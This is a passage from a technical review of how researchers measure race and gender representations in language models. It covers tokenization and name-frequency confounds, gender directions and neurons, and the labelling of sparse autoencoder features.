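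Closing 80% of the gap required activations from Layer 2 for two-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. Across twelve models, two-piece words took 1–5 layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and 5–10 in older designs such as GPT-2. These layers are earlier than those where Kaplan and colleagues could read the word most reliably, probably because the two studies measured different things. By Layer 2, the activation contains enough information for later layers to finish the word, but it doesn't yet resemble the word's own vector.

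The two papers disagree about what the MLPs do. Kaplan and colleagues think the MLPs retrieve the word from an internal lexicon. When they removed the MLP outputs that matched a split country name, the model's accuracy at naming the capital fell from 88% to 41%. Removing random outputs lowered it to 74%. Busigin and Pinter argue against a lookup because the quality of the rebuilt word changed smoothly when they scaled the MLP output up or down. But scaling would probably have a gradual effect even if the output came from a lookup. The question matters for rare names, since a lookup would fail for a name the model hasn't stored, whereas combining the pieces might still work.

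Splitting a word in an unusual place can keep the model from processing it as that word. When Busigin and Pinter split "gender" into "g" and "ender", the late-layer activation was almost the same as for the whole word (a cosine of 0.98), and "equality" was still among the most likely next tokens. With "ge" and "nder", the cosine was 0.36 and the model predicted "8" and "k". When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model continued as if "d" began a new word such as "draft" or "diet". A tokenizer would not normally produce these splits. The study could not test words that always take several tokens, including many personal names, because it needed a single-token version for comparison.

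### Which token to measure

Researchers should take a group word's activation from its last token, at a layer where the model has combined the word's pieces. In models such as Llama, later tokens don't affect an activation, so the activation at an earlier piece doesn't depend on how the word ends. If a tokenizer splits both "Liberian" and "Libertarian" after "Liber", the activation at "Liber" is identical at every layer in "My neighbour is a Liberian" and "My neighbour is a Libertarian", and a direction computed there cannot separate the nationality from the political view.

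The last piece of a word is also ambiguous until attention has brought in information from the earlier pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies this step in GPT-2 by analysing the model's weights rather than running text through it. One attention head in the first layer links "iens" most strongly to a preceding "sap" (as in "sapiens"), and next to "Al" (as in "Aliens"). Before that layer, the vector at "iens" is the same for both words, apart from its position in the text.

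Hu et al. and Karvonen and Marks averaged over all tokens in a text, which includes the last piece of a name but mixes it with the other tokens. Averaging also gives more weight to names with more pieces. In a text with ten other tokens, a one-token name contributes 1/11 of the average (9%), while a three-token name contributes 3/13 (23%).

### Neurons that follow spelling

Shared word pieces also affect the neurons that Hu and colleagues labelled with racial groups. The table shows part of the token lists for three of these neurons.

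| Label | Model | Tokens connected to the label | Tokens connected mainly by spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | Llama-3.1-8B | "colonial", "colonization", "colonies" | "colon", "Colonel", "Colin", "icolon" |
| White | Mistral-7B | "Russian", "sov" | "Russell", "rust", "Rug", "ruin", "Ruth" |
| Asian | Mistral-7B | "Asia", "asia" | "asis", "Async", "Ash", "ass" |

"Colon" is probably in the first list because it is a piece of longer words. A model writes one token at a time, so if the tokenizer splits a word such as "colonizer" after "colon", a neuron that helps to write the word has to promote "colon". The same token can also mean a punctuation mark or a part of the body, and "icolon" looks like the end of "semicolon". "Colonel" and "Colin" are unrelated to colonies, which suggests that the neuron also promotes similarly spelled tokens. The paper's main table leaves out both.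 Meaning also matters, because the list includes 殖, the first character of the Chinese word for colonising. Even a neuron purely about colonialism would be a proxy, since colonial history also involves India, Africa and Latin America.

The second list probably arises because "Russ" can begin both "Russian" and "Russell". "Rust", "Ruth" and "ruin" share only their first two or three letters with "Russian", so the neuron seems to promote many words that start with "ru". Another Mistral neuron with the label "White" favours "Moscow", "Soviet", "Polish" and "Stalin". These words are spelled differently, so that neuron is more likely to represent the region.

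The "Asian" neuron is the least convincing, because apart from two spellings of "Asia", hardly anything on its token list suggests the group. "Asia", "asis" and "Async" (a programming term) share the letters "as", but other tokens, such as "ox" and "ym", don't.

A list of fragments can also be more meaningful than it looks. One of Qwen's neurons for "Black" favours "Ken", "Nam", "Liber", "Bot", "Tanz", "Burk" and "Ug". These could be the beginnings of Kenya, Namibia, Liberia, Botswana, Tanzania, Burkina Faso and Uganda. By itself, "Liber" could equally begin "Libertarian", but it is unlikely to be a coincidence that all seven fragments fit African countries. The neuron probably represents African countries, which are only a proxy for Black people.

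Researchers could test what activates the "colon" neuron by comparing texts about colonels and semicolons with texts about Navajo reservations that contain no word beginning with "colon". They could also feed the model the word "colonial" split in different ways, such as "colon" and "ial" or "col" and "onial". If the model rebuilds the word equally well from both splits but the neuron activates only for the first, the neuron is responding to the piece "colon".

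### First names that take different numbers of tokens

A contrast set of first names can mix names that are a single token with names split into several. For example, a tokenizer may have one token for "Emily" but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, 2026) checked 497,583 first names, mainly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all of them.

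The group comparison used 7,469 names. Each had at least 100 bearers, with at least 70% belonging to the same racial group and at least 70% to the same gender. The percentages in the table are the shares of names that were a single token in at least one tokenizer.

| Group associated with the name | Women's names | Men's names | All | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 35.1% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 1 |
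| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35.6% | 57.3% | 46.4% | 1.55 |
| Hispanic | 16.7% | 37.5% | about 24% | 0.47 |
| Black | 12.1% | 25.2% | 17.6% | 0.42 |

The odds are the chance that a name is a single token divided by the chance that it isn't. The last column compares each group's odds with those of White-associated names of the same frequency, length and gender. The ratio of 0.42 for Black-associated names means that if a White-associated name has a 50% chance of being a single token, a comparable Black-associated name has a chance of about 30%. Without adjusting for these three factors, the ratio would be 0.24, so they explain only part of the gap. After adjustment, the odds for men's names are 3.36 times those for women's names.

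The adjustment uses a name's frequency among voters, whereas tokenizers depend on its frequency in text. Nayeem and Rafiei also counted a name as a single token if any of eight versions of it was one, including lowercase ones. A name such as "Hunter" may therefore count as a single token because of the ordinary word "hunter", which would make single-token names more likely to be ambiguous.

### Effects inside the model

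Nayeem and Rafiei then tested whether the number of tokens is related to what a model represents about a person. They formed 200 pairs of names, 25 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. In each pair, one name was a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other took two or three tokens in all of them. They chose the pairs with the lowest values of

m = |Δ log count| + 0.25 |Δ length| + 1.5 |Δ race share| + 1.5 |Δ gender share| + 0.25 c,

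where Δ is the difference between the two names, the shares describe how many bearers belong to the group, and c is 1 if the first letters differ and 0 otherwise.

The models read a description of, say, a fellowship applicant that ended "In one adjective, [name] seems". At a middle layer, the researchers used vocabulary reading to obtain the probabilities P(a) of selected adjectives, and computed

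S = Σ_a P(a) w_a.

The weight w_a measures how strongly an adjective expresses the concept. For a fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. In the clinical setting, the concept is concern about the patient, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one. Half of the pairs were used to choose the adjectives and layers, and the results below come from the other half. In these results, a positive number means that S was higher for single-token names.

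| Concept | Average of three models | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Average at the final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship: promise | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring: competence | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical: concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending: trustworthiness | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

Raising the probability of "excellent" by 2.6 percentage points and leaving the other adjectives unchanged would produce an increase of 0.131. The averages come almost entirely from Qwen. Llama's gaps are much smaller but mostly in the same direction, and Ministral's are close to zero. By the final output, the gaps for hiring and clinical concern had reversed. The models therefore process the two kinds of names differently, but the results don't show that people with single-token names get better treatment.

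The gaps on the first half of the pairs closely predicted those on the second. Subtracting the first half's average gap from the second half's reduced the fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004, and the other three by 73–88%. This makes it unlikely that a few odd names produced the result. But both halves came from the same matching procedure, so any difference that the procedure missed would appear in both.

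Nayeem and Rafiei computed a direction for each concept from positive and negative adjectives. They added it to the activation of one name in a pair, subtracted it from the other, and asked the model to choose between the two people. They then reversed the change and compared the choices. The probability of choosing the single-token name differed by 0.153 in Qwen, 0.155 in Llama and 0.094 in Ministral, and 595 of the 600 results had the expected sign. In Qwen and Llama, the effect was larger than with random directions or directions for unrelated concepts. In Ministral, this was clear only at a slightly earlier layer. The experiment shows that a direction for competence or promise can influence a choice, but not that the number of tokens does, because the researchers changed the concept and not the tokenization.

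Nayeem and Rafiei similarly write of their whole study that they "do not treat tokenization as an isolated causal explanation". They could not observe how often each name appears in the training data, which could affect both its chance of getting its own token and what the model learns about it. One way to isolate the effect of tokenization would be to split a single-token name artificially, as Busigin and Pinter did with ordinary words. This keeps the name and its occurrences in the training data the same, although the model may perform worse on an artificial split than on one that was common in training.

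### How token count enters a difference of means

The effect on a demographic direction is easy to calculate in a simple model. Suppose each name's activation is a sum of two parts: g if the name is Black-associated, and t if it is a single token. If p_B and p_W are the shares of single-token names in the two lists, the difference of means is

d = (g + p_B t) − p_W t = g + (p_B − p_W) t.

With the shares that Nayeem and Rafiei found, p_B − p_W = 0.176 − 0.472 = −0.296. Let g and t be the invented vectors (1, 0) and (0, 3), so that being a single token has three times as large an effect as the group. Then d = (1, −0.89), which has a cosine of only 0.75 with g. The next table gives the dot product of each type of name with d and with g.

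| Type of name | Activation | Dot product with d | Dot product with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-associated, several tokens | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| White-associated, several tokens | (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0 |
| Black-associated, single token | (1, 3) | −1.66 | 1 |
| White-associated, single token | (0, 3) | −2.66 | 0 |

A Black-associated name with one token scores lower along the direction d than a White-associated name with several tokens. An auditor who used d to measure "Blackness" would mostly be measuring tokenization.

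Some evidence suggests that real models have a direction like t. Busigin and Pinter computed a difference of means between split words that Llama2-7B rebuilt well and ones it rebuilt badly. When they compared one word of each kind, the well-rebuilt word scored higher along this direction 94% of the time, and 97% when they recomputed the direction for words in natural sentences. If a model rebuilds the names on one list less reliably than those on the other, the difference of means between the lists will probably include some of this direction.

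Researchers can remove t from d by matching the lists so that both contain the same share of single-token names, which makes p_B − p_W zero and d equal to g. The matching has to use the tokenizer of the model under study, because the same name can be one token in one model and two in another. Researchers can also estimate t by comparing single-token names with split names within one racial group, then compare that estimate with their "race" direction.

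Other differences can remain after matching. Suppose the White-associated names are still more common in the training text, and this shifts the difference of means by −0.4 in a third entry. The direction is then (1, 0, −0.4), and its cosine with g is 0.93. This is much better than 0.75, but the direction still partly represents how common a name is. Matching also changes which names are on the lists. If researchers use only single-token names, they lose more than four-fifths of the Black-associated ones, and those that remain may be unusually famous or also be ordinary words.

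### Name frequency

Researchers encountered the problem of name frequency in older word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 metropolitan areas in the United States. They trained a model on tweets from all areas, continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and measured anti-Black bias in each result with a standard test. For every pleasant or unpleasant word w, the test computes

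s(w) = (average cosine of w with White names) − (average cosine of w with Black names).

The bias score is the sum of s(w) over the pleasant words minus the sum over the unpleasant ones.

This score had a correlation of 0.23 with the area's average result on a psychological test of implicit racial bias, and the association was still 0.22 after controlling for poverty, education, population and region. When van Loon and colleagues instead controlled only for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, it fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The same control also made the associations with four other measures non-significant. The evidence that name frequency explains the association is weaker for residential segregation, because the coefficient was −0.12 with either the name control or the standard controls.

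Van Loon and colleagues' proposed explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and that word vectors tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names then end up closer to negative words, no matter what anyone writes about the people who have them. Black names are rare in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so these areas get high bias scores. Scores were lower in areas where surveys found more racial resentment, the opposite of what a measure of prejudice should show.

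The size of the effect may be different in current language models because they do not give each word a single fixed vector, but a name's popularity still affects their output. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) asked six models to choose between two first names to complete a sentence. Across 300,000 responses, the models chose popular names and White names more often, and popularity had a stronger effect than race. A direction computed from common White names and rare Black names could therefore reflect popularity as much as race.

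Official registers are an imperfect way to control for name frequency, because they count people, not mentions in text. For models with public training data, such as OLMo, researchers can count the names in that data and match the lists on those counts. They would need to exclude ordinary uses of words such as "hunter", which would make some names look far more common than they are.

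## Checking gender directions

English marks a person's gender with common words such as "she" and "he", so researchers who study gender don't depend on an ambiguous label like "black". But sentences about women and men usually differ in their pronouns, names and titles, and often in the jobs, hobbies and traits they mention. In languages such as Spanish, articles and adjectives differ too. A direction computed from such sentences can mix all these differences with the person's gender.

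### The she–he direction and the verb "to grandfather"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) computed an early gender direction in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* by subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", using word vectors trained on Google News. The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro", "skipper" and "protege". The researchers preferred this pair to "woman" and "man" partly because "man" can also mean humanity, serve as an exclamation, or be a verb, as in "man the station".

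No single pair is free of such problems, so Bolukbasi and colleagues combined ten pairs and kept the main direction that their differences share. They also tested each pair by classifying other words according to which of its two words they were closer to. One test set contained words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and the other contained stereotypes, such as "sewing". The pair "she" and "he" was correct for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypes. "Mary" and "John" did better on stereotypes (87%) than on definitions (75%), while "female" and "male" did better on definitions (84%) than on stereotypes (75%). The choice of words therefore affects how much stereotype a gender direction contains.

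The difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather" contains more than gender because "to grandfather" also means to exempt existing cases from a new rule. Equalize, one of the paper's methods for removing bias, makes the two words differ only along the gender direction by replacing everything else in their vectors with the pair's average. If "grandfather" has 0.4 of the legal sense and "grandmother" has none, both end up with 0.2. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a language model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and Equalize removes this distinction. Their alternative, Soften, changes the original vectors less.

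A direction can also carry gender when it is computed without gendered words. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted "football" from "softball" and found "pitcher" and "receptionist" among the occupations closest to "softball". By their measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", but none of that between "pitcher" and "softball". The direction represents both a sport and the gender of the people who typically play it.

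### A gender vector for current language models

In *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), Cyberey and colleagues extracted gender vectors from eight language models. Their method scores each sentence by the probability that the next token is a female word minus the probability that it is a male one, then uses the scores to sort and weight the sentences. They used 800 prompts for each gender. The list of female words contains "female", "feminine", "woman" and "girl", but also "she", "her" and "hers", and the male list has the corresponding words.

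Cyberey and colleagues validated the vectors on new sentences from the same dataset, with mostly reworded instructions. They measured how closely a sentence's position along the vector matched its score, then removed the vector from the activations and measured the scores again. The bias in the table is the root mean square of the scores, which is 0 if female and male words are equally likely after every sentence.

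| Model | Correlation with the score | Bias before | After removing the difference of means | After removing the weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
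| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

Removing the weighted vector reduced the score in every model, usually by more than removing the ordinary difference of means. But even when the correlation is high, the vector can miss some of what the model uses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation is 0.98, yet removing the vector left about half of the original score.

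"Bias" is also a questionable name for this score. Many of the sentences state the person's gender, so a model that outputs "female" when the sentence contains "her" is correct, but this output still raises the score. Lowering the score on these sentences means the model can no longer output the gender they state.

The validation shows that the vector tracks and controls which gender word the model is about to write. It can't separate a person's gender from pronouns, because pronouns appear in the sentences, in the score that produced the vector, and in the score that tested it. Half of the sentences have no gendered words, but they may not help much. In most models the scores cluster near −1, 0 and 1, so many of these sentences were probably in the neutral group and contributed little to the contrast. The pronouns in the word lists may matter less, since the models had to continue phrases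 such as "The gender described is", which are more naturally completed with "female" than "she". Recomputing the score without pronouns would show how much they matter.

Two further tests used other tasks. In the first, the models filled in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Adding the vector made female pronouns more likely, subtracting it made male pronouns more likely, and removing it left neutral pronouns as the most likely choice. This confirms that the vector transfers to new sentences, but the output was again just pronouns.

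The second test is better evidence that the vector represents more than pronouns. Cyberey and colleagues asked what job a person with a given first name has in a given industry, so neither the question nor the expected answer contained a gendered pronoun. In Qwen-1.8B, feminine names scored on the female side of the vector, masculine names on the male side, and neutral names nearer the middle. Removing the vector reduced the gaps between feminine and masculine names for most common job titles, including "nurse" and "software engineer". The vector must therefore respond to something that names share with the original sentences, which could be the person's gender or the stereotypes the dataset was designed to contain.

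Longer outputs from the same model illustrate the link between gender and stereotyped traits. When Cyberey and colleagues steered a description of a man called Robert towards female, he became a woman who works for a fashion company, wears pencil skirts and takes yoga classes. When they removed the vector from a description of a woman called Tiffany, the text still used "she" and "young woman", but Tiffany changed from a devoted mother into a muscular professional athlete. The pronouns may have stayed the same because the model could copy the gender from the prompt. Each example is a single random sample, so they don't measure how strong the link is.

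A gender direction may also represent a style of writing. *It's How You Ask* (2026) computed a difference of means between prompts written with features associated with women's language, such as hedges and tag questions, and matching prompts with features associated with men's. Adding a moderate amount of this direction made a model's answers hesitant, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", and larger amounts made the text break down. Someone who labelled this direction "female" would be measuring uncertain wording, regardless of the writer's gender.

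### What separates "king" from "queen"

The textbook example of a gender direction is the difference between "king" and "queen". In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) split such words into components using independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are furthest from a normal distribution. The reasoning is that a meaningful direction should have large values for a few tokens and values near zero for most others. They applied ICA to the input vectors of Qwen 3.5 2B, before any context enters the model, and labelled the components by hand. The table shows some of the five strongest components for each word.

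| Pair | Components in both words | Feminine word only | Masculine word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen, king | Royal | "Woman, Female", "Letter Q" | "Letter K", word form, common tokens |
| mother, father | Parent, relation to a child | "Woman, Female", "Birth, Pregnancy" | "Men, Male" |
| actress, actor | Acting, film, creating | "Woman, Female" | Action and activity |

Subtracting "king" from "queen" gives a vector that includes gender, but also the letters Q and K and some word structure. Subtracting "father" from "mother" gives one that also includes pregnancy. Averaging over many pairs reduces the parts that belong to only one pair, such as the letters. It does not remove a form that several pairs share, so a direction computed from "actress", "waitress" and "duchess" may partly represent the ending "-ess".

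The pairs are also lopsided. "Queen" and "actress" have a component for women among their five strongest, but "king" and "actor" have none for men among theirs. A direction from these pairs might represent "explicitly female" against "unspecified" rather than female against male. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly found that even the word "male" was on the female side of the gender direction in their word vectors. They speculate that phrases such as "male nurse" could be the reason. Neutral words offer a simple check. If "monarch" and "parent" lie close to "king" and "father" instead of halfway between the pairs, the direction is probably one-sided.

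The component labels are working descriptions based on examples, and a component outside the top five may still be present. Labels of this kind were reasonably reliable in a separate audit of 150 random components from three models. The annotators were highly confident in the labels for 127 components, and a second expert fully supported 121 of those labels and partly supported the other six.

### Neurons that favour gendered words

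Yu and Ananiadou (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, looked for individual neurons behind gender stereotypes in Llama-7B. They compared how the model ranked possible next tokens after two prompts. After "The nurse is a", "woman" ranked 15th and "man" 109th. After "The guard is a", "man" ranked 4th and "woman" 189th. The table shows the four neurons they identified as gender neurons. A positive activation promotes the tokens in the second column and suppresses those in the third, and a negative activation does the reverse.

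| Layer | Tokens favoured | Tokens at the other end | Activation for "nurse" | Activation for "guard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "herself", "woman", "actress", "lady", "femme" | "himself", "male", "mascul", "gentlemen" | 0.15 | −0.04 |
| 14 | "himself", "male", "mascul", "his", "boy" | "herself", "woman", "lady", "actress" | −0.06 | 0.18 |
| 18 (attention) | "himself", "gentleman", "Mr", "Men" | "herself", "actress", "femme", "girl" | −0.41 | 0.38 |
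| 20 | "herself", "mother", "daughter", "sister" | "himself", "son", "father", "brother" | 1.09 | −0.03 |

These lists are much easier to interpret than most of the race lists discussed earlier. The neurons clearly promote gendered words of several types, including pronouns, titles, family words and an occupation. But "nurse" and "guard" don't specify anyone's gender, so in these sentences a stereotype activated the neurons. Calling them "gender neurons" describes their output but not what activated them. Researchers could compare "My brother is a nurse" with "My sister is a nurse" to test whether the neurons also respond to a person's actual gender.

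Many of the neurons that contributed to the gendered answers were not specific to gender. Yu and Ananiadou found "general neurons" in the first few layers that respond to the marker at the start of the text, before the model has read any words. Two of them ranked among the ten most important neurons across 1,000 gender examples. Switching off these two lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic. A neuron can therefore be important for a gendered answer because the model needs it for almost any answer.

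Yu and Ananiadou then edited 50 neurons, leaving out those that act mainly at the start marker and checking the rest for effects on arithmetic. The difference between male and female sentences on a bias test fell from 0.95 to 0.81, and reading comprehension stayed at 63.5%. An earlier selection method reduced the difference further, to 0.73, but reading comprehension fell to 28.5%. A lower bias score can come from damaging the model, so researchers should test unrelated abilities before they conclude that the edited neurons encode gender.

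### Grammatical gender

In Spanish, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine, although neither has a social gender. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate this grammatical gender from the gender of people. They collected almost 6,000 inanimate nouns each for Spanish and French and placed them in neutral template sentences. They subtracted the average activation for one grammatical gender from the average for the other in the final layers of four BERT-like models.

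Xiao and Li tested the direction by removing it and measuring how much the gap between masculine and feminine words shrank. The gap fell by 96–99% for inanimate nouns that they had not used to compute the direction, but by only 8–24% for 100 pairs of occupations in each language, such as "profesor" and "profesora". This suggests that the models represent something about female and male professionals that is separate from grammatical gender.

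The paper gives two conflicting definitions of these gaps. Under one of them, the researchers measure the gap along the same direction d that they have just removed. If d has length 1, every word vector e then gives

(e − (e·d)d)·d = e·d − e·d = 0,

so the occupations would keep none of their gap. The reported numbers make sense only under the other definition, which measures gaps along a "semantic" direction based on words for women and men. On that reading, a direction built from words about people also separated masculine from feminine objects, and nearly all of that separation came from grammar. How strong it was to begin with is unclear, because the results give only proportions.

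The remaining gap for occupations may not be purely social either, since "actor" and "actriz" also differ in spelling. A stricter test would use words whose grammatical gender does not depend on the person, such as the Spanish "víctima" (victim), which is feminine even when the victim is a man.

The method for computing the direction also mattered. Averaged over all settings, removing the difference-of-means direction reduced the noun gap by 93%. Removing the direction found by linear discriminant analysis, which corrects for covariance as the probe weights do in the earlier example, reduced it by only 44%. Removing a direction that detects grammatical gender well may therefore leave much of the gender information in place.

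Evidence from larger generative models is more limited. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) studied features for masculine gender and other grammatical concepts in Llama 3 and Aya-23. For most concepts, it found several features that work across nearly all the languages it tested. A feature that works across languages is unlikely to depend on spelling, but most words for men are grammatically masculine, so a shared masculine feature could represent either grammatical gender or men.

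Grammar can also affect how models depict people. In *Beyond Content* (2025), prompts with masculine grammatical gender in five European languages raised the share of men in generated images by an average of 51 percentage points over English equivalents. Feminine grammar raised the share of women by only 3 points. These results concern images, so they don't show where or how the models represent grammatical gender and people's gender.

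### Tests for a gender direction

Researchers can check whether a gender direction depends on pronouns by computing it from pronoun-free sentences about aunts and uncles, then testing it on sentences with "she" and "he". If they use a score based on the model's next word, they should also remove pronouns from the score's word list. Success would show that the direction doesn't depend on pronouns, though it could still depend on other gendered words.

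Using gendered nouns instead of first names avoids the differences in frequency and token count that affect names. The nouns need checking for other senses, because "father" can mean a priest, "sister" a nun and "queen" a bee. They should also vary in form, so that they don't all end in "-ess" or contain "man".

To separate gender from stereotypes, researchers need test sentences that cover every combination of the two. Liu and Han examined a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active parts), which a public database had labelled as encouragement. Its activation was 99.5 for "She's passionate about books, travel, beauty, and all things cheese", 77.0 for the same sentence about a man, and 40.75 for a sentence about a man who likes cars, football and video games. Liu and Han conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative. But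 changing the interests lowered the activation more than changing the gender did, and the comparison lacks a sentence about a woman who likes cars, football and video games. With all four sentences, researchers could estimate the effects of gender and interests separately and check whether they add up.

Comparing languages helps separate the gender of people from pronouns and grammatical gender. Finnish uses the same pronoun for women and men and has no grammatical gender, so a direction that distinguishes "äiti" (mother) from "isä" (father) in a Finnish test sentence cannot rely on gendered pronouns or grammar in that sentence. Spanish allows the opposite test, because its nouns for objects have grammatical gender even though the objects have no social gender. Both tests require a model that handles the language well.

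The table uses invented numbers to show what four directions might produce. Each column gives the average projection over many examples of the first kind of text, minus the average over many examples of the second.

| What the direction represents | Aunts minus uncles | "She" minus "he" in a list of words | Knitting minus fishing, gender unstated | Feminine minus masculine objects in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
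| Gender of a person | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Pronouns | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Stereotyped traits | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Grammatical gender | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The first row has a small value for knitting because a model may guess that the person is a woman. To check this, researchers can state the gender first, as in "My uncle loves knitting". The value for a direction that represents the person's gender should then depend on "uncle", while the value for one that represents stereotyped traits should still depend on "knitting".

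## Interpreting sparse autoencoder features labelled with a group

To compute a difference of means or train a probe, researchers choose texts about a group and look for a direction that separates them from other texts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions from text without group labels, and a person or a language model names them afterwards. This method has no contrast set for an ambiguous group word to distort, but the word can still mislead whoever names the direction.

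### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation x̂. Minegishi and colleagues write the standard version as

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc),

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each f_i(x) is the activation of one feature, and d_i is the direction that this feature adds to the result. Training chooses the matrix W_enc, the vectors b_enc and b_dec, and the directions d_i to minimise

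‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features but larger errors. In the main experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, the activations had 768 entries and the autoencoder had 24,576 features.

In the invented example from the first section, the sentence about the black car, (1.2, 1.6), scored 1.2 along the group direction g = (1, 0) because g overlaps with the colour direction c = (0.6, 0.8). An encoder can remove the effect of this overlap by using the weights (1, −0.75) for the group and (0, 1.25) for the colour. The sentence about Black patients, (2, 0), then gets 2 for the group and 0 for the colour, while the car sentence gets 0 and 2. With g and c as the decoder directions, the autoencoder reconstructs both activations exactly. The encoder weights for the group differ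 from g because they subtract the overlap with the colour, just as probe weights can differ from the activation pattern.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction, not separating a word's meanings. A single feature for the word "black" may allow good enough reconstruction whatever the word means in a given text.

### How features get their labels

There are thousands of features, too many to study by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The labelling model reads texts that activate a feature and writes a short description. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Neuronpedia, a public database, provides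 such labels for many open models. These labels describe what activates a feature, not how the feature affects the model's output.

A high label score does not guarantee that a feature responds to new texts like the ones behind its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested features on texts that a language model had written to resemble each feature's activating examples. Eight features with label scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of these texts, although the way the texts began may explain three of the failures. *DECODE* (2026) describes a related problem called feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but arbitrarily fails to activate on some instances, which activate a different feature instead. For instance, a feature for Black people might stay inactive on "African-American" because another feature covers that term.

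Labels can also hide the influence of spelling. Ronge and colleagues examined a Llama-3.1-8B feature labelled "references to coffee" and found that it also activated on "coffin". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature at an earlier layer of the same model has almost the same label ("mentions of coffee and related terms") but also activates on coffee in German and Japanese texts, so it can't depend only on English spelling. A feature labelled with the word "Morocco" responded to the letters "mor", and one labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded to exposure in photography.

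Short labels often fail to distinguish features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found 106 labels used for more than one feature. According to the experts' notes, some features labelled "plural nouns" responded mainly in algebra and others in scientific writing.

The evidence for social groups is more encouraging. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026) selected features that responded differently to stereotypical and non-stereotypical answers, such as "grandfather" and "grandson" as the person who struggles with a phone. Only 139 of the 1,741 selected Llama features had a public label, and 123 of those labels matched the social category, such as age or disability. The other 16 features included one for "OLD"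 in computer code and one for "_bi" in texts about history. The study did not include race.

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also looked up the output token closest to each feature's direction. Some of these tokens make sense only with the feature's label. For example, "Down" and "Multiple" are the closest tokens to features about chronic illness and accessibility, probably because of Down syndrome and multiple sclerosis. In one set of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, 46.9% of the selected features were closer to some token than 99% of random directions were. In another set for the same model, only 8.8% were. Whether the closest token helps interpret a feature may therefore depend on the autoencoder as much as on the language model.

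### The feature that best predicted Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, searched for race features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used hospital discharge summaries, one per patient, of adults who had reported their race as white or Black. They ran each summary through the model, passed the activations from a middle layer through a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features, and recorded each feature's highest activation in the text. They then used a linear probe to identify the features that best predicted race.

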